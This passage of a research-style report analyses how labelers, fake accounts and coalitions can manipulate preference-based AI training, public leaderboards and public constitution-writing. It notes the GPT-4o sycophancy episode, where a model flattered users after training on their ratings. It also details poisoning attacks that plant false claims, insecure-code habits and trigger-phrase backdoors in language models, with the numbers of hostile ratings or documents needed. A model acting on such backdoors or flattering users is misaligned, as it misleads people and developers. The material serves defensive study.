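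*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives the equations behind this result. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the observed rate, apart from a correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit. An answer that wins more often therefore gets a higher score.

Suppose 100 labelers rank three answers like this:

| Labelers | First | Second | Third |
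|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 15 | A | C | B |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | A |

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 75% against C, for an average of 57.5%. A gets the highest score.

The ten people who like C best cannot get it, but they prefer B to A. If six of them say that B is better than C, B wins 81% of its comparisons with C and its average win rate rises to 60.5%, ahead of A. Nobody has changed a label that compares A with B. One person who honestly prefers B, then C, then A can also put B ahead of A by using three extra accounts that repeat those preferences.

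Siththaranjan and colleagues base their claim that labelers have an incentive to misreport on research into Borda voting, and don't test it on real labelers. They also show that honest labels can lead to poor results, because a comparison doesn't record how much the labeler cares. In their example, most customers of an assistant for college applicants come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. The few who need the information lose far more than the others gain. Procaccia and colleagues proved that no algorithm can rule out such errors. Even with two labelers, two answers and unlimited honest comparisons, the learned scores can be arbitrarily far from the labelers' average values.

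Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of scores to each answer, instead of a single number, to reveal disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of their method, the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when each half was used alone, but only 53% when the halves were combined. A drop like this could alert a developer to a bloc of labelers with a different standard, but the developer couldn't tell from it whether the bloc was honest, coordinated or a single person with many accounts.

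### Copies of an answer

Duplicate answers can also distort a Borda count. Suppose the same 100 honest labelers also judge C′, a near copy of C. They split evenly between C and C′, and they treat both alike in comparisons with A and B. A still wins 60% against every rival. B wins 40% against A and 75% against each of C and C′, which averages 63.3%, so B gets the highest score. B gains because it does better than A against C, and C now counts twice.

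This can happen by accident because developers often use language models to write the answers, and a model may write many similar ones. Whoever chooses the answers for comparison could also do it on purpose, without adding a labeler or changing a label.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. If C and C′ each count half, the averages return to 60% and 57.5%. They proved that near copies can't change the scores much under this method. They also tested it on answers to a single prompt, with language models in place of human labelers. Copies affected the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one.

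A developer can't simply treat similar labelers like near copies of an answer, because a near copy adds little information about what people want, while two people who agree each have a preference that counts.

### How one labeler can change the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues study a setup in which each answer has measurable features, such as detail and warmth, and each of $k$ labelers has a private weight for every feature. A labeler's value for an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the labeler's weight for it. Each labeler compares $n$ pairs of answers that the developer has chosen in advance. An honest labeler picks between the answers in a pair with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for their true weights, while a dishonest labeler picks as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model with the highest average value to the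 labelers.

In this setup, labelers show the strength of a preference by how consistently they choose. A labeler who values one answer 5 units more than another picks it more than 99% of the time, compared with 73% when the difference is 1 unit. A labeler can therefore exaggerate a mild preference by always picking the same answer.

The paper's main example has two labelers, here called Ann and Ben. Ann cares only about detail, so her weights are (1, 0), and Ben cares only about warmth, so his are (0, 1). Answer A has features (1/2, 1/2), and answer B has (3/4, 0).

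| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Ben, honest | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Ann, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with Ann's false report | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labelers are honest, a developer who maximises total value chooses A. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the developer chooses B, and she gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example to show that one published method for learning from diverse labelers isn't strategyproof. A similar example shows the same of MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to make the worst-off labeler as well off as possible. Ann's false report makes her look like the worst-off labeler under A.

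The damage can be much larger. Suppose nine labelers each value A at 1 and B at 0. Ann values A at 0 and B at 0.01, and B contains a lot of rhyme, which nobody cares about. If she labels as though she loved rhyme enough to value B at just over 9, the developer chooses B, and the total value falls from 9 to 0.01. The general proof has the same structure, and the loss approaches 100% as the value Ann really places on B approaches 0. The manipulation works only because the method accepts weights from Ann that are about as large as the other nine labelers' weights combined. A tighter limit on each labeler's weights would have prevented it here.

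### What strategyproofness can cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof training method with $k$ labelers reaches no more than $1/k$ of the highest possible welfare. More data doesn't improve this limit.

The proof turns elections into labeling problems. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature. Each labeler values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at close to 0. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, it must therefore follow one labeler, choose between two fixed answers, or use a lottery over such rules.

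Now suppose ten labelers have ten different favourites but share the same second choice. That second choice is worth almost 10 in total, and each favourite about 1. A rule that follows one labeler picks that labeler's favourite. A rule that can only ever return one of two answers could include the shared second choice, but if many answers might be that second choice, it will miss most of them. The method therefore gets about a tenth of the possible welfare in at least one such case.

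### The median method, step by step

The theorem covers methods that must work whatever answers are available. By restricting what is possible, Kleine Buening and colleagues get a much better result from an algorithm they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights behind the labels. The region shrinks as the labeler compares more pairs.
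3. Choose one set of weights from each labeler's region and take the median for every feature separately. Repeat this for all possible choices to get a set of possible medians.
4. Score each possible trained model by its value under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

The crucial assumption is that the developer can set every feature independently. Formally, the average features that trained models can achieve must fill a rectangle, or a box in higher dimensions. The best model for a given set of weights then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of each median matters.

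Exaggeration is then useless, as in the earlier vote on a scale, if the developer knows the reported weights exactly. If Ann wants more detail but the median weight on detail is negative, reporting a larger positive weight can't make the median positive.

With a limited number of labels, estimation errors can change a sign, so the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ can gain at most a constant times

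$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if the labeler's pairs reveal little about some of the models that the developer could train. Labelers can't change $\kappa_i$ through their picks, because it depends only on the pairs they see. Four times as many comparisons per labeler cut the limit in half, leaving aside changes in $\kappa_i$.

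If all labelers are honest, the average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ measures how poorly the labelers' pairs cover the best model. The same bound holds if labelers exaggerate without changing the sign of any weight, since that can only make the signs easier to estimate.

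The second term grows with the number of labelers. If their number doubles, each must compare about four times as many pairs to keep the term from rising. The guarantee is therefore better suited to a small panel whose members each compare many pairs than to a feedback button that millions of people press occasionally.

The first term is supposed to shrink as more labelers join, but the proof treats the median weight in a large group as close to the average, which isn't always true. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so more of the feature would raise total welfare. But the median stays at −0.1 however many labelers join in these proportions, so the algorithm keeps the feature as low as possible. In the Pell Grant example, too, a majority's weak preference conflicts with a minority's strong one.

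The box assumption is also hard to satisfy with a language model. More detailed answers are usually longer, and a developer can't always change detail and length independently.

### Strategyproof but not false-name-proof

To extend the two-labeler example to false names, suppose Ann labels honestly under each of several names, Ben labels honestly under one, and there are enough labels to learn everyone's weights exactly.

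| Ann's names | Total for A | Total for B | Choice by total | Median weights | Choice by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | A | (1/2, 1/2) | A |
| 2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | tie | (1, 0) | B |
| 3 | 2 | 9/4 | B | (1, 0) | B |

If the developer adds up the values, Ann ties with two names and wins with three. If the developer uses the median for each feature, she wins with two because her weights then outnumber Ben's.

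This example doesn't meet the algorithm's assumption, because a developer who can choose only A, B or a mixture can't set detail and warmth separately. An example with only one feature, such as answer length, does meet it. Suppose length can range from −1 (very short) to 1 (very long). Ann's weight for length is 1, while Ben's and Cara's are −1. The median is −1, so the model writes very short answers. If Ann takes part under three names, the weights are 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the median is 1 and the model writes very long answers. Ann could not have gained by misreporting under one name, and she reports her true weight under all three. A training method can therefore be strategyproof without being false-name-proof, even when all its assumptions hold.

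Ann has to compare enough pairs under each name to rule out a negative weight for it. Until she does, the algorithm's pessimism may cancel that name's influence. This adds work for each name, though a script could do the labeling.

The method doesn't stop coalitions either. Suppose a developer can set detail and humour separately, each between −1 and 1, and the labelers have these weights:

| | Detail | Humour | Value if all are honest | Value if Ann and Ben trade votes |
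|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Ben | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Cara | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

If everyone is honest, both medians are negative, and the model writes plain answers without jokes. But Ann can agree to support humour if Ben supports detail. Both medians then become positive, Ann and Ben each gain 4, and Cara is worse off. Either of them could do better by breaking the agreement, since honest reporting is always best for a person acting alone. If Ben goes back to opposing detail while Ann still supports humour, he gets 4 instead of 2. Like a bidding ring in a first-price auction, the agreement therefore needs trust or some way to check what each member reported.

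### Labels without intensities

The trouble in the Ann and Ben example arose because Ann could claim stronger feelings than she had. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when labels can't express how strongly a labeler feels.

They also assume that people's values are weighted sums of known features. The model faces many choices between two answers, and each person's welfare adds up over these choices. Under a rule called voting by issues, each choice is a separate vote. The probability that the model picks an answer depends only on who prefers it, never falls when the answer gains a supporter, and is 1 if everybody prefers it. This rule is strategyproof because voting for the answer you like less can't help you on that choice and doesn't affect the others.

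Ordinary RLHF is close to such a rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from the earlier result that RLHF matches a randomly drawn labeler on a single pair of answers, and extend it to many pairs, provided the mix of pairs is the same in training as in use. With many pairs, RLHF no longer matches the random labeler on each pair, but the trained model's overall effect on each person's welfare is the same as if it followed a randomly drawn labeler each time.

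RLHF is strategyproof if labelers always pick the answer they prefer. Real labelers waver, which gives them some room to gain by misreporting. For example, someone who slightly prefers A, and honestly picks it 55% of the time, can get more of A by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive a bound on how far RLHF is from the ideal rule when labels are noisy.

Despite this, the six people in the Borda example gained by lying about B and C, because only the answer with the highest score mattered. If the model instead varied its answers in proportion to the labels, their lie would make it choose B over C more often, the opposite of what they want. Developers who push a model harder towards high scores move away from the proportional case and give labelers more reason to lie.

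False names remain a problem in either case. The strategyproof result allows any division of influence among labelers, as long as their reports don't affect it. In RLHF, a labeler's influence on a pair depends on their share of the labels for it, so a person can gain influence by submitting labels from extra accounts. A person can also gain influence under one name by labeling more, and someone who labels ten times as often as everyone else gets ten times the weight. A developer could give every account equal weight regardless of how much it labels, but that would make extra accounts more valuable.

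Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared rules using real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers (the last from 2,387 labelers). In the worst case, following a randomly drawn labeler can lose nearly all the possible welfare, for example when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. This pattern didn't arise in the four datasets, so the loss was limited. The theoretical limits may be too pessimistic for many real populations. But Wojtowicz and colleagues assumed that the fitted preferences were honest and that each labeler was a separate person, so they didn't test resistance to manipulation.

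### Payments and track records

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) let labelers express how strong their preferences are but charge them for their influence. Each labeler reports how often the model should give each answer. In one example with two answers, A and B, Ann wants A 60% of the time and everyone else wants it 20% of the time. The developer takes the lowest share that anyone gives each answer, 20% for A and 40% for B, and rescales these to total 100%, so the model gives A one third of the time. If Ann claims to want A about 87% of the time, the lowest share for B falls to about 13%, and the model gives A 60% of the time, as she wanted.

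To prevent this, Park and colleagues choose the result with the smallest total distance from all the reports. They charge each labeler the amount by which their report increases the others' total distance. This is a version of VCG, and they prove that it makes honest reporting a dominant strategy. They suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or a company could deduct it from labelers' pay.

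The charge is vulnerable to false names, as VCG is. Suppose Ann wants A all the time, Ben never wants it, and distance is the squared difference between the shares, so the result is the average of the reports. Ann gets A half the time and pays 0.25 if she uses one name, but gets it 90% of the time and pays 0.01 in total if she uses nine. The total is small because each name moves the result only slightly and the other eight are counted as people who welcome the change.

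Older schemes work without charges. Rawat mentions output-agreement methods, which reward labelers for giving the same answer as others. If such a scheme compares two accounts that belong to the same person, that person can earn the reward by giving the same answer from both.

A developer could also base a labeler's influence on their record. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan in which labelers give feedback in turn, and the developer gradually shifts weight to the most accurate one. The labelers in that method want to influence the estimated rewards, not the finished model. The method requires a standard of accuracy, which is hard to define when labels express people's own values. And a labeler who has lost influence has a reason to start again under a new name, unless newcomers start with very little influence.

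In February 2026, An and Du still listed among open problems how to make learned voting rules resist coalitions and how to make AI training resist strategic labelers. A brief search of 2026 preprints found no formal model of labelers with several identities or of coalitions of labelers, although *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Conitzer and Yokoo's work on false names. The nearest substitute may be the research on corrupted feedback that Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast with their own. It assumes that an attacker controls some fraction of the data, without modeling the attacker's goals. Labels from false names or a coalition can fit this assumption, so these methods might limit the damage without identifying anyone, if the developer can estimate how large the fraction could be.

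## Ratings from the crowd: how many fake votes or labels it takes

To use methods designed for corrupted feedback, a developer has to estimate how much of the data an attacker could control. Several research teams have measured how much an attacker would need, using simulated ratings or copies of past votes rather than attacking a live rating system. Their results range from about a hundred ratings to tens of thousands of votes, depending largely on whether honest people are judging the same thing as the attacker.

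### Clicks that changed a deployed model

The best evidence that user ratings can change a widely used model's behavior is still the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which involved no attacker. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI also used clicks to help decide whether to launch the model. It gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their reactions, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Someone with enough false accounts could therefore try to influence both the model's training and the decision to launch it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when such tests look good.

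The episode doesn't show how many clicks it takes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't include the number of ratings or their weight in training in its account.

### A hundred hostile ratings among ten thousand

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tried to measure what one ordinary user could do. Their attacker can write prompts and rate answers, but can't write the answers or edit the training data directly. A false claim can therefore enter the data only if the model sometimes produces it and the attacker rates those answers highly. They trained an open model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on a mix of simulated ratings of this kind and ordinary preference data.

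| What the hostile ratings favoured | Hostile ratings | Ordinary ratings | Type of test | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about an invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | two choices | 5% | 51–65% |
| False financial news | 200 | 1,800 | two choices | 34% | 81% |
| False financial news | 100 | 10,000 | two choices | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | open-ended | – | 60% |
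| False claims | 5,000 | 5,000 | open-ended | – | 16% |

In the two-choice tests, the model picked between a sound answer and a false one, so guessing would lead it to pick the false one 50% of the time. A result of 51% means the model had lost its preference for the sound answer, not that it had come to prefer the false one. The results for financial news are clearly higher, but they started from 34% because the small model was already unreliable on such questions.

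The attack mostly failed to plant false facts when the model was asked open questions, the kind people usually ask a chatbot. With up to 5,000 ratings in total, as many as 40% of them hostile, the model kept giving its original answers. Some answers changed, but only in a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile ratings. The attack did work on code, where hostile ratings favoured a shortcut that switches off a security check and the trained model used it in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily strengthen what a model already does than replace what it has learned. This would also fit the GPT-4o case, if the clicks amplified an existing tendency to flatter.

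The results also depended on the training method. Those in the table come from a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers, the figures for the invented animal were only 11% in two-choice tests and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to the earlier ones, but 11% is far below 51%.

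The attack barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed it. However, commercial developers may filter ratings in ways the researchers couldn't test.

### When honest data dilutes false data

In the financial news experiment, the number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of text. The researchers planted documents meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. The intended behaviour was to produce gibberish.

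The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team also fine-tuned existing models on example answers, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

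These were documents and example answers, not preference labels, and the backdoors were simple. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. More training on clean text weakened one of these backdoors.

If the required number stays constant, a developer can't count on growth in honest data to make a few false accounts harmless. Growth does help when the new labelers judge the same pair. In the earlier example of 100 labelers, 30 false accounts cut A's majority from 73% to 56%. If 10,000 honest people judged that pair and split in the same proportions, those 30 accounts would cut the majority only to 72.8%. But if the 9,900 newcomers all judged other questions, A's majority on this one would still fall to 56%.

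A backdoor is an extreme case of the second situation, because hardly any honest text contains the trigger phrase. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that they got their results because the hostile ratings all pushed the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings on other subjects did little to push it back.

Theory also suggests that a small number of fake labels isn't always enough. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds preference data may need a large amount of it to mislead RLHF. The paper also describes more efficient attacks that reverse a few carefully chosen labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attackers who alter labels in an existing dataset this way. Someone with false accounts can normally only add labels, so the results on reversing labels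 apply better to a dishonest vendor or an intruder.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, much as a developer does when training a reward model. An attacker has to outweigh the votes of the many honest people who judge the same models.

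Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that an attacker could recognise most models from their answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model appears.

Moving one of the top five models up one place took between 322 and 1,236 fake votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127, but moving the last of the 129 models up four places took only 381. Much of the difference comes from how many honest votes each model had, which was 47,703 for the fifth-placed model and 2,443 for the last. Even the 381 fake votes equalled 16% of the last model's honest votes.

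The simulated attacker also had to enter 206,000 prompts to cast the 3,127 votes, because many comparisons didn't include the target.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use comparisons that don't include the target. Bradley-Terry scores depend on each other, so a vote between two rivals can change the target's rank, just as false labels on B and C changed A's position in the Borda example. After 20,000 comparisons, an attacker who voted only on the target gained four places on average, while one who used every vote gained about ten. Hundreds of votes were enough for smaller gains.

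*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that adding fewer than 2,000 votes to a set of about 100,000 Arena votes could move many models up two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, so the same gain there might take up to 100,000 added votes. Unlike the backdoor, this attack gets harder as honest participation grows.

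Fleisig and colleagues also found that participants can raise a target model's ranking while voting honestly, by choosing prompts that suit it, such as prompts in a language it handles unusually well. This attack raised some models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 such votes had an effect. A developer could respond by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. In reward learning, though, this could also give more weight to a small group made up mostly of hostile ratings.

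### Close races and clear leads

Some rankings are so close that they can change without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can be enough to change a ranking. The number of false votes needed therefore depends on the size of the lead as well as the number of voters.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, propose publishing that number with each claim. The site would announce that one model leads another unless more than a stated number of votes are false. In the vote of 73 to 27, 46 false votes for B would produce a tie. The certified number has to be smaller because some of A's lead could be due to chance. As votes accumulate, the certified number grows by nearly 46 for every 100 new votes that split the same way. It grows only half as fast if the attacker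 can reverse real votes, since each reversal narrows the lead by two votes.

In tests on 1.8 million Arena votes, Khosravi and Huo found that a few hundred rigged votes could make ordinary confidence intervals support a false ranking. Their method certified that clear leads would hold despite about 2,000 forged votes, but it couldn't certify one version of GPT-4o as better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it compared all pairs of models at once.

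New models are easier targets because they have fewer votes. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena tests an unreleased model until it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more. If a model had only 1,000 votes, a few hundred false ones would be a large share of the total.

### What the site did, and where the votes go

Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to the site's operators in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on voting rates and checks for malicious users. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. It also discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. When the study appeared, the operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

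Min and colleagues tested several defences in simulation. Suspending users who kept entering the same vote removed 80% of the gain from a simple attack. Comparing each user's votes with normal patterns caught some attackers, but those who cast about a fifth of their votes normally were detected only 20% of the time and kept most of their gain. Discarding votes against a clear favourite still left gains of six or seven places, and it also removes honest votes for the weaker model.

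Arena votes can also become training data. LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, promised in March of that year to publish 20% of the votes periodically and offered early access to developers who wanted to improve their models. Arena still shares conversations with such developers and in public datasets. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, a researcher's blog post, argues for releasing all the data so that no developer can train on more of it than the others. Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure*, an investment research page, reports that Arena has trained its own product on more than 5 million votes. A false vote meant to change a ranking could therefore become a preference label, though none of the leaderboard studies measured its effect on a trained model.

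### Filters for ratings from strangers

A company can test hired labelers with questions whose answers it already knows, but it can't easily do this with users, who write their own prompts. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) suggest showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than careless users, who pick at random.

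If careful users choose the stronger model with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

When $\mu$ is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 90% of the time, a half-attentive one 70% and a careless one 50%. The developer estimates each user's attentiveness, $\eta$, from their record and trains only on the more attentive users' labels.

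Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each and kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. Training on those users' labels instead of all the labels raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, the filter had no usable signal and the win rate didn't change.

The filter is designed to catch careless labelers rather than hostile ones. Suppose an account labels 45 of 50 pairs carefully and uses the other five to promote a false claim, picking the stronger model half the time in those five. Overall, it would pick the stronger model 86% of the time, compared with 90% if it labeled every pair carefully, and its estimated attentiveness would be 0.9. An honest user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers could get a lower estimate.

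Developers can also watch for unusual patterns across accounts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends tracking how fast ratings arrive and looking for sudden changes, such as a 400% jump in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region. A slow attack from many regions would be harder to notice.

For some tasks, a developer can do without outside ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on rewards from automatic rule checks gives attackers no preference labels to corrupt. Such checks work for a maths problem with a known answer, but they can't determine which values the public wants a model to follow.

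### From ratings to identities

Huang and colleagues include the number of accounts in their estimate of an attack's cost. If an attack needs $N$ ratings and each account may submit at most $m$, the attacker needs $N/m$ accounts, rounded up. The table applies this formula to the results above, assuming that every hostile rating gets through.

| Result | Hostile ratings or votes | Accounts at 1 each | At 10 each | At 50 each |
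|---|---|---|---|---|
| False financial news, 73% in two-choice tests | 100 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Invented animal, up to 65% in two-choice tests | 200 | 200 | 20 | 4 |
| False claims in 16% of open answers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Last Arena model up four places | 381 | 381 | 39 | 8 |
| Fifth Arena model to first | 3,127 | 3,127 | 313 | 63 |
| Two or three places among 100,000 votes | up to 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 40 |
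| The same among 5 million votes, if growth is proportional | up to 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The cap has to cover everything an account contributes to one round of training. With a limit of 10 ratings a day, one account could submit the first row's 100 ratings in ten days.

Limiting how many comparisons each user may see also protects Arena better than limiting how many votes each user may cast. With a limit of 50 comparisons per user, the attacker who moved the fifth model to first would need 4,120 accounts, compared with 63 under a limit on votes. Min and colleagues' method weakens this protection because it uses every comparison.

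A cap alone does little if accounts are cheap. At the $1 per account assumed in the section on voting, the ten accounts for the false financial news would cost $10. Hiding from a filter raises the cost. If only five of an account's 50 labels can be hostile, an attack that took two accounts now takes 20, plus 900 careful labels as cover. Identity checks could make each account much more expensive.

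Random sampling can also protect against fake ratings. If an attack's success depends on the number of hostile ratings that reach training, a developer who trains on one rating in a hundred forces the attacker to submit about 10,000 ratings instead of 100, which takes 1,000 accounts at 10 ratings each. The developer also loses 99% of the honest ratings, which matters little for common questions but could leave almost none for rare ones.

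## Constitutions written with public input

Organisers who want the public's help in writing an AI's principles must decide who may take part, who proposes statements, how to count the votes, who edits the result and how to train on it. False accounts can do the most damage while people are proposing statements and voting. The organisers' staff handle the later steps, so anyone who wants to influence those steps has to persuade the staff.

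### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) and believe it produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public.

A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the project, gives the two screening questions. One asked which topics people had recently discussed with friends and family, and the other asked which news they had read. Only people who picked "Generative AI/Chat GPT" both times could take part, because participants in unscreened pilots had been confused and had submitted off-topic statements. The screen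 did little to keep out false accounts, since the right answer was on a list of five or six options and a person with several panel accounts could have passed several times.

Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They changed Polis so that participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

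The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which statements to remove, following criteria set in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that couldn't be implemented through a constitution, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

The organisers then ranked these by "group-aware consensus" (explained below). Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they worked down the ranking until they also had 95. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. Three people merged similar statements by hand and reworded the results as instructions to the grader, the AI that compares answers during training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

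Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written with public input and one written by the company. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The models did equally well on language and maths tests. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, a difference that Anthropic calls clear but small.

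Anthropic used the same training prompts for both constitutions, and thinks this was probably a mistake because some public principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. If no training prompt touched on a principle, it could be in the constitution without influencing the model, and someone who had cheated to get it adopted could have gained nothing.

Huang, Liao and colleagues report no attack on the process. In their chart, the two opinion groups that Polis found have 708 and 386 members, a total of 92 more than the final sample. This is probably because the chart predates the removal of participants whom the organisers considered invalid. Anthropic's post doesn't explain what made a participant invalid, but the organisers published their code and the data from before and after the removal.

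### How Polis counts votes

A simple majority vote would let a large group impose its views on a smaller one. Polis tries to prevent this by finding groups of people who vote alike and looking for statements that every group supports. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method:

1. Put the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Record agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fill each gap with the average vote on that statement.
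2. Leave out participants who voted on fewer than seven statements. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* notes that some analyses use a stricter limit. (The project is the nonprofit behind Polis.)
3. Use principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, to place the participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together.
4. Divide the map into two, three, four or five groups, whichever number gives the clearest separation.
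5. Estimate the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiply the estimates.

If $A_g$ members of group $g$ agree with a statement and the group casts $N_g$ votes on it in all, the score is

$$\prod_{g}\frac{A_g+1}{N_g+2}.$$

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, so a group with no votes on a statement gets an estimate of 1/2. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement, because $N_g$ includes passes.

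With two groups, a statement needed about 85% agreement in both to reach the cut-off of 0.723, or more in one to make up for less in the other. This rule was stricter than a majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the collective process as a kind of majority rule among those who take part. If everyone in the group of 708 and 70% of the group of 386 had agreed with a statement, it would have scored 0.70 and missed the cut-off, despite the support of 89% of participants.

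### A manufactured minority

The product gives a small, united group a veto. Take an invented example in which 1,000 genuine participants form two groups of 500, and 80% of one and 70% of the other agree with a statement. The score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Now someone adds 50 accounts that all vote the same way:

| What happens to the 50 accounts | Share of all votes in favour | Agreement by group | Score |
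|---|---|---|---|
| They don't exist | 75% | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.56 |
| They disagree, and Polis puts them in the second group | 71% | 0.80, 0.64 | 0.51 |
| They disagree, and Polis makes them a third group | 71% | 0.80, 0.70, 0.02 | 0.01 |
| They form a third group but don't vote on this statement | 75% | 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.28 |
| They form a third group and agree | 76% | 0.80, 0.70, 0.98 | 0.55 |

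In the third row, the new group's factor is (0 + 1)/(50 + 2), or about 0.02, which cuts the score from 0.56 to 0.01. Even a statement with unanimous support among the genuine participants would score only about 0.02. Fake voters can therefore block a statement with less than 5% of all votes, whereas they need a third to block a change under the status-quo rule of Shahaf and colleagues.

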